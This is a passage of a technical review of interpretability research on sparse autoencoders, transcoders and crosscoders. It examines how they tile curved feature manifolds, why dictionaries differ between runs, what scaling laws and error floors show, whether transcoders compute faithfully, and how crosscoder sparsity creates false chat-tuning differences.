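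They tested these SAEs on sentences built around concepts such as temperature, age, colour, year and day of the week. One template was "Today it's … degrees Fahrenheit outside", with 150 temperatures. As in the synthetic test, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the variation each set could reconstruct. Averaged over concepts and SAE types, the explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the manifolds' own dimensions. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

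This is good evidence that the SAEs do not use compact groups, but several things could make the dilution look worse than it is:

- Latents that cannot be negative need between k + 1 and 2k atoms to cover a k-dimensional space around the origin, so even an ideal SAE could level off at twice the manifold's dimension.
- Nobody knows the true contribution of a concept in Llama, so the variation between test sentences may include differences unrelated to the concept.
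- Some SAEs may not have finished training. With 128 active latents, the TopK SAE with 65,536 latents explained 84.8% of the variance and the one with 32,768 explained 86.1%, although a larger dictionary should do at least as well.
- An average over all the concepts and SAE types could hide some manifolds that an SAE captures well.

The researchers also plotted how strongly individual latents respond along a manifold, a plot neuroscientists call a tuning curve. On the years manifold, the responses rise and fall smoothly, and those of neighbouring latents overlap. In most of the SAEs, some latents respond to the last digit of the year, so they activate every ten years, while others carry information about the decade.

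If years lie on a single curve, a latent for the last digit responds at many separate places along it, so the latent is not a patch of that curve. It would be a patch of one circle if Llama places each year on several circles at once, as Feucht and colleagues found for numbers, because years with the same last digit share a position on the circle with period 10. Llama 3.1 splits a year such as 1987 into the tokens "198" and "7", and the researchers recorded activations at the last token, so a simpler possible explanation is that these latents just detect which digit that token is.

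For the days of the week, they sampled points throughout the space spanned by the three directions in which the activations varied most, and coloured each point by its most active latent. Each day had its own region, where a different latent was most active. The shapes of the regions depended on the type of SAE, as Hindupur and colleagues would predict. TopK separated the days by angle, while L1 used flat boundaries.

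We would expect an SAE to learn one latent for each day if it divided a circle into arcs, but also if the model had seven separate features with similar directions for neighbouring days. The plot alone is not enough to tell which is true. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about months, noting that twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle.

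### Whether curves explain unstable dictionaries

The paper also proposes that curved geometry explains three known problems with SAEs. Dictionaries differ between training runs because many bases or tilings fit the same manifold. Steering with a single latent is unreliable because it pushes the activation off the manifold. Automatic labels are poor because one latent shows only part of the concept. The paper argues for these explanations but does not test them directly.

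The first has a sound mathematical basis, since the four atoms on a circle can turn freely. The only related experiment compares different types of SAE instead of different seeds. The researchers used optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The atoms of different SAEs matched weakly, and so did their codes on random text, but their codes on points from a known manifold matched well. They conclude that the SAEs share the geometry but not the individual latents. But any two SAEs that reconstruct a curve accurately must encode positions on it, so some agreement of this kind is almost guaranteed.

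A circle also produces less instability than expected by the usual measure. If four evenly spaced atoms turn by an arbitrary angle, each new atom is within 45 degrees of an old one, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707. Every atom would count as matched, because the usual threshold is 0.7. With eight atoms the similarity is at least 0.92, and finer tilings make the dictionary look more stable still. This agrees with Lim and colleagues' finding that atoms in crowded regions are more stable than isolated ones. Tiled circles are therefore an unlikely source of the "orphan" latents that Paulo and Belrose found.

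SAEs can disagree more on features with more dimensions. If an SAE has one atom in each direction along each of d axes, rotating the axes can reduce an atom's best match to a cosine of 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions. Tiling could also explain cases where two SAEs have similar atoms but their latents are active on different inputs, because shifted arcs would have this effect. Nelson and colleagues found such a pattern in TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, though they suspected optimisation problems.

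Gerasimov and colleagues ran the closest test with different seeds. In their synthetic experiment, atoms in a shared plane reappeared only a quarter of the time, but the plane held 20 separate directions rather than a continuous curve. If the atoms had covered the plane evenly, rotation alone could not have made so few reappear at a threshold of 0.7, so the atoms probably left gaps or mixed in directions from outside the plane.

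On GPT-2, the unstable atoms together span most of the activation space. This is compatible both with many small curves in different places and with no curves at all. The explanations of the unstable latents count somewhat against curves, because they tend to mention substrings and punctuation, not dates, numbers or colours. GPT-5 predicted whether a latent was stable from its explanation alone, with an accuracy of 0.88. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results do not prove that every unstable latent comes from an arbitrary choice of basis.

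Hindupur and colleagues suggest that instability may also arise because each type of SAE has its own biases about how concepts are arranged. This could explain why a TopK SAE and an L1 SAE differ, but not why two TopK SAEs do.

A direct test would be to train several SAEs with different seeds and check whether the latents for a known curve, such as the days of the week, are less stable across seeds than other latents that fire equally often.

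### Whether curves explain poor steering and labels

The claim about steering also makes sense geometrically. If Monday is at (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1, Tuesday is 51 degrees further round. Adding 1.25 times the north atom moves Monday to Tuesday's angle, but the result is 1.6 times as far from the centre as Tuesday. No positive multiple of the north atom can move Monday to Wednesday's angle, because it is more than 90 degrees from Monday's.

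It is less clear how much this affects a model's output. Engels and colleagues found that when they moved points on the calendar circles, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle, so a point too far from the center may still produce the intended answer. The steering experiments in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* did not include single-latent steering for comparison, so they cannot show that leaving the manifold makes such steering unreliable.

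The paper claims that inspecting one latent at a time will miss the meaning or suggest a false one. Goodfire, the company where the researchers did the work, gives a milder example in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*. One latent on the temperature curve has the label "Cold weather and its effects", and another, at the opposite end, has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are accurate for their part of the curve, but neither shows that the two latents belong to the same scale.

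Gerasimov and colleagues found that labels are worse for unstable latents. 4.5 times as many stable latents as unstable ones had a perfect score on a test of whether a label predicts when a latent is active. This does not show that curves cause either the instability or the poor labels.

### The case that nothing is lost

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* argues that if an SAE reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve their geometry, though they may not organise it in a useful way. The researchers found some support for this view using days and colours. They chose the three best latents for each concept and projected the activations onto the space spanned by the corresponding atoms. This recovered the continuous shape more faithfully than plotting the latent values did. At least for these concepts, a few atoms pointed in suitable directions even though the codes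 scattered the curve.

Peng and colleagues use a similar result to defend the view that features are one-dimensional. They show that one-dimensional SAE latents can reconstruct circular structure for dates and colours, so finding a circle does not refute the idea that activations are sums of single directions. Latents can also help researchers find a curve, as they did with character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

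Preserving the geometry is a low standard, however, because the original activations already have it, and an SAE is meant to divide them into parts that people can understand separately. Most of the SAEs in the Llama test also left 11% to 15% of the variance unexplained, some of which could come from the finer shape of the curves.

Some networks seem to divide curves into pieces themselves. InceptionV1, an image model, has about ten neurons that each respond to curved lines in a particular range of orientations, although two neurons could in principle store the sine and cosine of the angle. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Chris Olah and Josh Batson studied why this might happen, using a toy network whose features lay around a circle, with nearby features active together. In results they called extremely preliminary, the network formed discrete units. They suggested that such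 "emergent discretization" might be what researchers mean by features.

Fel and colleagues interpret the same InceptionV1 neurons differently. They found one group of 16 atoms that covers every orientation, with 89% of its variance in three patterns that repeat once, twice and three times around the circle. They conclude that the separate SAE latents for each orientation are an artifact of the SAE and not a property of the network. But the neurons are part of the network, and later layers use their outputs. For these neurons at least, the tiled description and the continuous one both correspond to something in the model.

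## Whether larger dictionaries solve the problem

Larger dictionaries correct some of the errors in smaller ones. In embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that most atoms of a small dictionary persisted in larger ones, and that a general latent for the prefix "a" reappeared in the largest. But a larger SAE can also lower its loss by dividing a common circular feature into narrower arcs. If this reduces the loss more than learning a rare concept would, the extra latents will cover finer pieces of concepts already in the dictionary, and the rare concepts will still be missing.

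### Common curves against rare concepts

Michaud and colleagues turned this worry into a mathematical model. Suppose feature i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations and the SAE gives it nᵢ latents. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss on that feature when it is present. If each latent serves only one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the losses add up. Training then amounts to choosing the numbers nᵢ that minimise

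Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N

where N is the size of the dictionary. Real SAEs break both assumptions, because absorption makes one latent serve two features and features in superposition overlap.

If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best SAE with N latents then covers the N most common features, so doubling the dictionary size doubles the number of features found.

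The result can be very different if every feature is a manifold on which the loss falls gradually, as n^−β. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α). At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount wherever it goes. For feature i that amount is βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), so

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

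The SAE finds a feature if nᵢ is at least about 1. How many it finds depends on whether β is larger or smaller than α:

- If β > α, then γ is below 1, and each common feature takes a shrinking share of the latents as the dictionary grows. The number of features found is proportional to N.
- If β < α, then γ is above 1, and each common feature keeps a fixed share of the latents however large N becomes. Since nᵢ is proportional to N × i^−γ, it reaches 1 when i is proportional to N^(1/γ). The number of features found therefore grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

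For α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. A dictionary 100 times larger then finds only about 29 times as many features, and the most common feature takes up roughly 30% of the latents. The loss still falls as a power of N, as it does when β is large. A loss that falls smoothly as the dictionary grows therefore doesn't show that an SAE is still finding new features.

A single manifold can be enough to cause this. In one simulation with α = 0.5, the most common feature was a manifold with β far below α, and every other feature needed only one latent. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million on the manifold.

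However, the simulation does not account for limited training data. With α = 0.5, the 100-millionth feature occurs a trillion times less often than the most common one. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens. Even if the most common feature were present on every token, we would expect only about the top 12 million features to appear at least once in that much text, so most of the 97 million latents could not have learned a rare feature.

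### Which case applies to real models

Brill (2024) developed the original version of this model in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* to explain how neural networks improve with size. Its exponent corresponding to β is a constant divided by the dimension of the manifold. Tiled manifolds in an SAE should behave similarly. With one active latent, doubling the number of atoms on a circle cuts the error to a quarter, so β is 2. On a D-dimensional surface, halving the spacing takes 2^D times as many atoms, so β = 2/D, which is below 0.5 only if D is more than 4. Days, dates and character counts each need only one coordinate, so curves like these should not use up latents as the simulation describes. Features with many dimensions could, but researchers have found few clear examples of them.

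Michaud and colleagues measured a much lower β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, using ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But 0.05 probably underestimates β, because the measured loss includes a sparsity penalty that never falls to zero. Subtracting the constant part of that penalty would make the curve steeper without changing the best allocation.

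Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence against the worry is that tiling stopped at about two latents per dimension when the points also varied in their distance from the origin. A manifold that can use only a few latents leaves the rest for other features, so the number of features found is again proportional to N. They consider such variation more realistic, but the result may not apply to TopK SAEs, which they did not test. They are also unsure what happens if a manifold ripples through many extra dimensions.

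Estimates of α are even less certain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents in two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active and found that the frequencies fell roughly as rank^−0.74 and rank^−0.57. They took this to suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their model defines the exponent as −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, and any positive β would then be large enough to avoid the problem. Neither reading is reliable, because tiling replaces one common feature with many rarer latents of similar frequency, which would flatten the slope. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that α might instead match the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which other researchers have put at 0.07 and 0.34.

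If SAEs were tiling curves finely, many atoms should have a very close neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found few such atoms in Gemma Scope. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one they examined further, all of these neighbours were dead latents. This is good evidence against fine tiling of circles, since 26 atoms evenly spaced on a circle would be that close to their neighbours. It is little evidence against fine tiling of features with many dimensions, because a sphere in eight dimensions can hold more than 100,000 atoms that are all further apart than this. Michaud and colleagues conclude that they do not know which case applies to real SAEs.

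### Scaling laws and error floors

Reconstruction error measures how much larger dictionaries help, but not what the extra latents represent. Gao and colleagues fitted the error at one layer of GPT-4 as a constant floor plus a power of the dictionary size. The fitted floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" found a floor in reconstruction error as dictionaries grew, which was surprising because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation. The paper suggests that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, the least structured being pure noise. When SAEs were trained on random noise in 768 dimensions, the error fell only as n^−0.04, where n is the dictionary size. At that rate, making the dictionary a thousand times larger removes about a quarter of the error. Over the range of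 sizes researchers can train, such a slow decline is hard to tell from a floor.

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov found a similar limit at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026). They trained BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 32 active latents and varied both the dictionary size and the number of distinct activations. With the longest training, increasing the dictionary from 16,000 to 128,000 latents raised the variance explained from 65.3% to 72.0%. Their fitted formula levels off at 76.0% as dictionary size and data grow without limit.

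This ceiling is an extrapolation from dictionaries that differ in size by a factor of eight, with one training run per setting. It also applies only to this level of sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE with 32,000 latents and about 100 active already explained 76.3%.

Wider dictionaries also needed more varied data. A dictionary with 16,000 latents came within half a percentage point of the best result with 20 million distinct activations, while one with 128,000 latents needed 160 million. Repeating activations can't replace variety, since an SAE cannot learn a feature that never appears in its data. However, more varied data did not always produce cleaner latents, as feature absorption rose with the number of distinct activations in the dictionaries with 32,000 and 64,000 latents.

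Engels and colleagues compared the errors of different-sized SAEs on individual tokens at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens, and multiplying a small SAE's errors by a constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well. This may be evidence that extra latents don't mainly supply missing rare concepts, since if they did, we might expect the error to drop sharply on the tokens that contain those concepts and hardly at all elsewhere. But difficult tokens may contain more features, in which case a larger dictionary could find some of them and still do worst on the same tokens.

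### Differences between layers

The limit also depends on the layer. With 32,000 latents, Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs explained 71.3% of the variance at layer 5 of Llama, 68.1% at layer 15 and 69.7% at layer 25. *The Geometric Wall* studies differences between layers using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B.

For each layer, the researchers estimated a width exponent, which measures how fast the error falls as the dictionary grows, at 50 active latents. At three layers of the 2B model it ranged from 0.23 down to 0.12, so quadrupling the dictionary would cut the error by 27% at one layer and only 15% at another. They then compared the exponents with four measures of the shape of each layer's activations:

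- Intrinsic dimension estimates how many independent ways the activations vary locally.
- Multi-scale curvature measures how much more variance escapes the best flat fit when a neighbourhood grows from 30 points to 200.
- Tangent variation measures how much the best flat fit tilts between nearby points.
- Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension varies within a neighbourhood.

Layers with higher curvature and dimension had lower exponents. Multi-scale curvature alone accounted for 98% of the variation between layers in the 2B model and 93% in the 9B model. But activation geometry changes smoothly through a network, so a layer's depth might predict the exponent equally well. To check this, the researchers divided the layers into four consecutive blocks and predicted each block from the others, leaving out the layers next to it. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction,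 and a negative value means that always guessing the average would have been better:

| Predictor | 2B, fitted layers | 2B, held-out blocks | 9B, fitted layers | 9B, held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Flexible curve (spline) in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
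| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The evidence for an error floor is weaker. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, which is too few to distinguish a floor from a slow decline. The researchers could therefore fit floors at only three layers in each model. In both models, the layers with higher dimension and curvature had higher floors. If the layers were independent, this order would occur by chance in both models about one time in 36.

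According to an appendix, when few latents are active, curvature leaves an error even in an infinitely large dictionary. This can't be right for a smooth manifold, because the error depends on the spacing between atoms, which shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The weaker claim in the paper's conclusion, that extra width removes the error only slowly, is plausible because the intrinsic dimension at the six layers is about 15 to 26. In 20 dimensions, halving the spacing takes about a million times as many atoms.

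### Whether curvature is the cause

Geometry predicted the exponent at the held-out layers better than a polynomial in depth did, but this is a weak comparison because polynomials often fail outside the range of their data, whereas the researchers measured geometry at the held-out layers themselves. Any other property measured there might also have done well if it changes through the network along with the exponent. After the researchers removed the variation that the flexible depth curve explains, geometry could not predict what was left, and depth could not predict what was left after they removed the variation that geometry explains. Neighbouring layers are also so alike that 68 layers provide far fewer than 68 independent observations.

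Multi-scale curvature, the best single predictor, may measure more than curvature. The flat fit uses about as many directions as the estimated intrinsic dimension. With 20 directions, it always captures at least two thirds of the variance among 30 points, but it is only guaranteed to capture a tenth of the variance among 200 points. Flat data with a lot of noise can therefore get a high curvature score. Activations that are sparse sums of fixed directions can also get a high score, because a wider neighbourhood includes points with different active features. Noise and a large number of active features would also make a layer harder to reconstruct with 50 latents, so either could produce the correlation without any curved features.

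Undertraining may also affect the results. Gemma Scope's largest SAEs, with a million latents, were trained on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what they would need by Gao and colleagues' estimate. Undertraining raises the error of the widest SAEs, which lowers the exponent and can create an apparent floor. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs on earlier layers of GPT-2 need more tokens, so the shortage may differ between layers. Undertraining probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the exponents in Gemma start high in the earliest layers, where it should have lowered them.

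The best causal evidence in *The Geometric Wall* comes from 150 synthetic manifolds whose dimension and curvature the researchers set independently. They trained TopK SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active at a time, using the same training rules at each size. For curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature explained 51% of the variation in the error that remained at the largest size, and dimension explained 23%. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat manifolds almost perfectly.

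The synthetic experiments show that curvature can leave an error that is hard to remove, but not that it does so in Gemma. Each dataset was a single smooth manifold, whereas a language model's activation probably combines many features. A useful control would build activations from noise and sparse sums of fixed directions, with no curved features, and vary the amount of noise and the number of active features. If the four measures still predicted the width exponent, the correlation in Gemma would not be evidence for curvature.

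## Transcoders and crosscoders

Enlarging an SAE's dictionary gives it more ways to reconstruct the same activations, whereas a transcoder adds a constraint. A transcoder predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so each latent needs an atom that helps reconstruct the output and an encoder row that can compute the atom's coefficient from the input. An SAE trained on the output might use a blended atom because it lowers the error, but a transcoder can use that atom only if one weighted sum of the input, followed by the sparsifying step, gives roughly the right coefficient.

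A transcoder has the same decoder and sparsity rules as an SAE, so it shares several of the SAE's limits. It needs several atoms to cover a curved feature, sparsity can still favor atoms that blend features, and different dictionaries may predict the output equally well. Transcoders add the risk that people read their weights as an account of how the block computes. For example, the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025) replaces a language model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder and draws a graph of which latents influence which on a given prompt. The graph explains the original model only if the transcoder computes in the same way as the blocks it replaces.

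### Right outputs by another route

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) calls this requirement mechanistic faithfulness. An SAE describes only what an activation contains, so an odd but accurate dictionary is at worst an awkward description. But a transcoder can match a block's outputs on the training data while computing them differently, just as two sorting programs can return the same list, so it may behave differently from the model on unfamiliar inputs.

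Olah's example is a block that takes the absolute value of each coordinate separately, using two neurons for each:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When the inputs were random and mostly zero, a transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned an extra latent that activated on p and output p, and the latents for the first three coordinates tilted so that they were inactive on p. The extra latent corresponds to nothing in the original block, which processes p like any other input. Training for sparsity favors this latent because p now needs one active latent instead of three. Absorption similarly reduces the number of active latents when one feature implies another.

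The substitute can go wrong when the input differs slightly from p. Suppose the extra latent has the value ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and the atom p. On p its value is 1, so the output is correct. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the true output begins (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent's output begins (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

The Jacobian shows this error even at p, where the transcoder's output is right. It is a table of how much each output coordinate changes per small change in each input coordinate. For the first three coordinates at p, the block's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output coordinate depends only on the matching input coordinate. The transcoder's Jacobian has ones in all nine entries.

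Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, which removed the memorising latent but left some of the others slightly tilted. A transcoder could avoid this penalty by using latents that have large weights but are barely active. Olah calls the results very preliminary. He would not want a perfect match between the Jacobians in a real model, because superposition should add many small terms to the model's Jacobian that do not reflect the features in use.

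Olah treats the extra complexity of describing a curve with many latents as a separate problem from unfaithfulness, which worries him more because an unfaithful account is false.

### Shortcuts across layers

A single-layer transcoder replaces one nonlinear step and has to match the model's state immediately afterwards, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because its latents also write to later layers. Suppose one MLP block turns "mardi" into "Tuesday" and the next turns "Tuesday" into "weekday". A single latent for "mardi" could write "Tuesday" to the first block's output and "weekday" to the second's. Both outputs would be correct, but the attribution graph would show "mardi" leading directly to "weekday". If someone changed "Tuesday" to "Sunday" between the blocks, the original model would stop producing "weekday",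 but the transcoder would still produce it.

The shortcut needs one active latent instead of two. Penalties that depend on atom length can also favour it. If the penalty treats all of a latent's atoms as one long vector, a single latent with two perpendicular or parallel atoms of length 1 in different layers has a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents have a total penalty of 2.

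A latent that writes to many layers may be a shortcut, or it may represent a feature that several layers build up together. The latent's weights alone may not show which case applies. Researchers designed cross-layer transcoders to represent the second kind of feature with a single latent. Matching the model's behaviour is still difficult, too. Barez and colleagues report that a full replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original on only about half of prompts.

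### A test with known neurons

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) compared 50 latents from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE trained on the MLP block's input. The researchers could interpret 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, a small difference.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, ran a more direct test by building a language model whose units they knew. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active, so its output is exactly a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. These neurons are fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly judged whether it was active on a text in 87% of cases, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

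The researchers trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and eight active. For every true output vector, they found the most similar atom in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random atoms in this 256-dimensional space would average about 0.24. The transcoder also had a lower normalised error (0.01 against 0.038), even though the SAE received the vector it had to reconstruct.

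Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra constraint of imitating a function. The encoders probably matter too. A single linear step on the block's input determines which neurons are active, so a one-layer encoder that makes the right choices exists for the transcoder. There may be no such encoder for the SAE, which has to work out from a sum which of 8,192 overlapping vectors it contains. Giving the SAE a stronger encoder would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder.

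The transcoder still did better with 4 or 16 active latents, and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka training, so its advantage does not depend on matching the block's exact sparsity rule. However, the test favoured the transcoder because in every version each latent responded to one direction in the input, as each neuron in this model does. Neurons in most current language models multiply two such responses together, which makes them harder for a transcoder to approximate. Even on this favourable test, the average cosine was 0.709, far from complete recovery.

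### Latents that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the latents of 13 open transcoders with the neurons in the blocks they imitate. The transcoders were trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters.

A neuron in these models has the value σ(g) × u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the input. The function σ leaves large positive values of g almost unchanged and suppresses negative ones, so the neuron is strongly positive when g and u are both large, and strongly negative when g is large and u is strongly negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two cases as separate units. The units' input directions are the sum and the difference of the neuron's two weight vectors, and their output directions are opposite. A latent counts as neuron-like if its encoder row and its atom both closely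 match the same unit.

With a cosine threshold of 0.6, neuron-like latents accounted for 38% to 83% of all latent activations about two thirds of the way through the models. They made up only 4% to 39% of each dictionary but were active much more often than other latents. Their share of activations depends on the threshold and the layers. With a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, it ranged from 14% to 59%. Neuron-like latents are also more selective than the neurons they resemble. In one Gemma transcoder, the median neuron-like latent was active about a third as often as its neuron.

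Copying a neuron can be faithful even if the neuron mixes several concepts, so the important question is what the other latents add. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with Jacobians. At a given token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents,

J = Σ dᵢeᵢᵀ

where dᵢ is the atom and eᵢ the encoder row of latent i. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP block's Jacobian, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, alignment was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. It was about the same for the neuron-like latents alone, and about 0.05 for the rest. In late layers of the Gemma models, a substitute that kept only the block's own most active neurons, with the same number active, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the full transcoder.

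The other latents therefore help predict the block's output but hardly reproduce how that output depends on the input, the same problem as in Olah's example. However, the measure favours latents that copy neurons. Suppose ten neurons with perpendicular directions and equal strength jointly compute one feature. A single latent for that feature could have an alignment of at most 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their combined Jacobian, while ten separate copies could reach 1. This may explain some of the gap, but 0.05 is still very low for all the remaining active latents together. The test also covers only small changes to the input, so it does not show the effect of switching a latent off.

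Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two cross-layer transcoders. The more a latent wrote to later layers, the less its encoder row resembled any neuron, with correlations of −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers they tested. Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would features that several layers compute together.

### Agreement between transcoder runs

Transcoders also vary between training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active latents and different random seeds. They counted a latent as shared if the other run had one with a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder row and the atom:

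| Dictionary size | Shared latents | Share of dictionary | Shared and neuron-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 to a million latents added only 1,600 shared latents, bringing the total to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that this is close to 20,480, the number of units they get by splitting each of the block's neurons in two. But fewer than half of the shared latents are neuron-like, so they only partly overlap with those units.

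Short training may explain part of the disagreement. Each run used about 490 million tokens, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement between SAEs kept improving for billions of tokens. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, the encoder rows of latents that were not neuron-like still had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting directions, while the rows of neuron-like latents had turned almost completely away from theirs.

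Results from JumpReLU transcoders weaken the claim that only copies of neurons are stable across seeds. In transcoders with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were shared between seeds and only 13,000 were neuron-like, so at least four fifths of the shared latents were not neuron-like. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these latents, which could be genuine combinations of neurons or blends that the training objective rewards in every run. Testing the Jacobian alignment of these latents separately would be a useful next step.

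The pattern also appears in SAEs. In two TopK SAEs trained on the output of the same block, 83% of neuron-like latents recurred in the other run, compared with 1.2% of the rest. For these SAEs, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared both the encoder rows and the atoms with the neurons' output directions, using a threshold of 0.5.

### Addition, line position and word pairs

In two of the best-understood computations in language models, many transcoder latents are copies of neurons. One of these computations is addition in Llama-3.1-8B, for which Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons to be important. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for latents that write to the same part of the block's output. In the largest search result, 63 of the 87 latents had atoms that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and their responses to different pairs of numbers were also similar to the neurons'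 responses.

Removing the contributions of all 87 cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Removing only the 63 close matches cut it to 75.2%, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. But removing both groups reduced accuracy much more than removing the 63 alone, so the 24 may partly substitute for the others.

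The second case is line position. Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at fixed widths and looked in Gemma 3 4B for latents that respond at particular points along the line, like those that Gurnee and colleagues found with a crosscoder. Seven of the eight latents they chose at layer 20 for their clear peaks followed the response of a single neuron, and most of the seven also matched that neuron's weights. The model's neurons already divide the range of positions much as these latents do, just as InceptionV1's curve neurons divide the range of orientations. However, only 27 of the 142 latents that passed a looser test across all layers were neuron-like.

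Transcoder latents detect specific word pairs much better than single neurons do. For each of 1,500 pairs, such as "public health", Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the latent or neuron in the first six layers that best detected the pair, then checked whether the text that activated it most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the latents and none of the neurons. The result depends heavily on the training method. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% for a plain TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

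Combinations of neurons carry information about word pairs. In Gemma, a classifier using eight neurons ranked a text with the pair above one without it at least 98% of the time. The transcoder gathers this information into single latents, which makes it easier to find. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the pairs as units.

A smaller example shows how a latent might usefully combine neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar strings such as "ted". One TopK transcoder had a latent whose strongest examples were all the token "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output directions had a cosine of 0.78 with that latent's atom, against 0.58 for the closest single neuron. In the Gemma Scope transcoder, the latents that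 mattered for this prompt only copied the three mixed neurons.

### False differences between models

Crosscoders are used to identify which latents two models or layers share. Researchers often use them to study how chat training changed a base model. Each latent then has one atom for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base atom is close to zero, researchers have taken the latent to be a concept that appeared during chat training.

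Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that an L1 crosscoder can produce such latents for concepts that both models have. Its penalty on a latent is

λz(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

where z is the latent's value, and d_base and d_chat are its two atoms.

The first error, complete shrinkage, occurs when a concept is weaker in the base model. If a concept is either absent or present at strength s in one of the models, the latent's best contribution to that model is s − λ/2, or zero if this is negative. With λ = 0.4, the latent for a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model contributes 0.8 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. An ordinary L1 SAE also shrinks latent values, but here the shrinkage creates a false difference between models.

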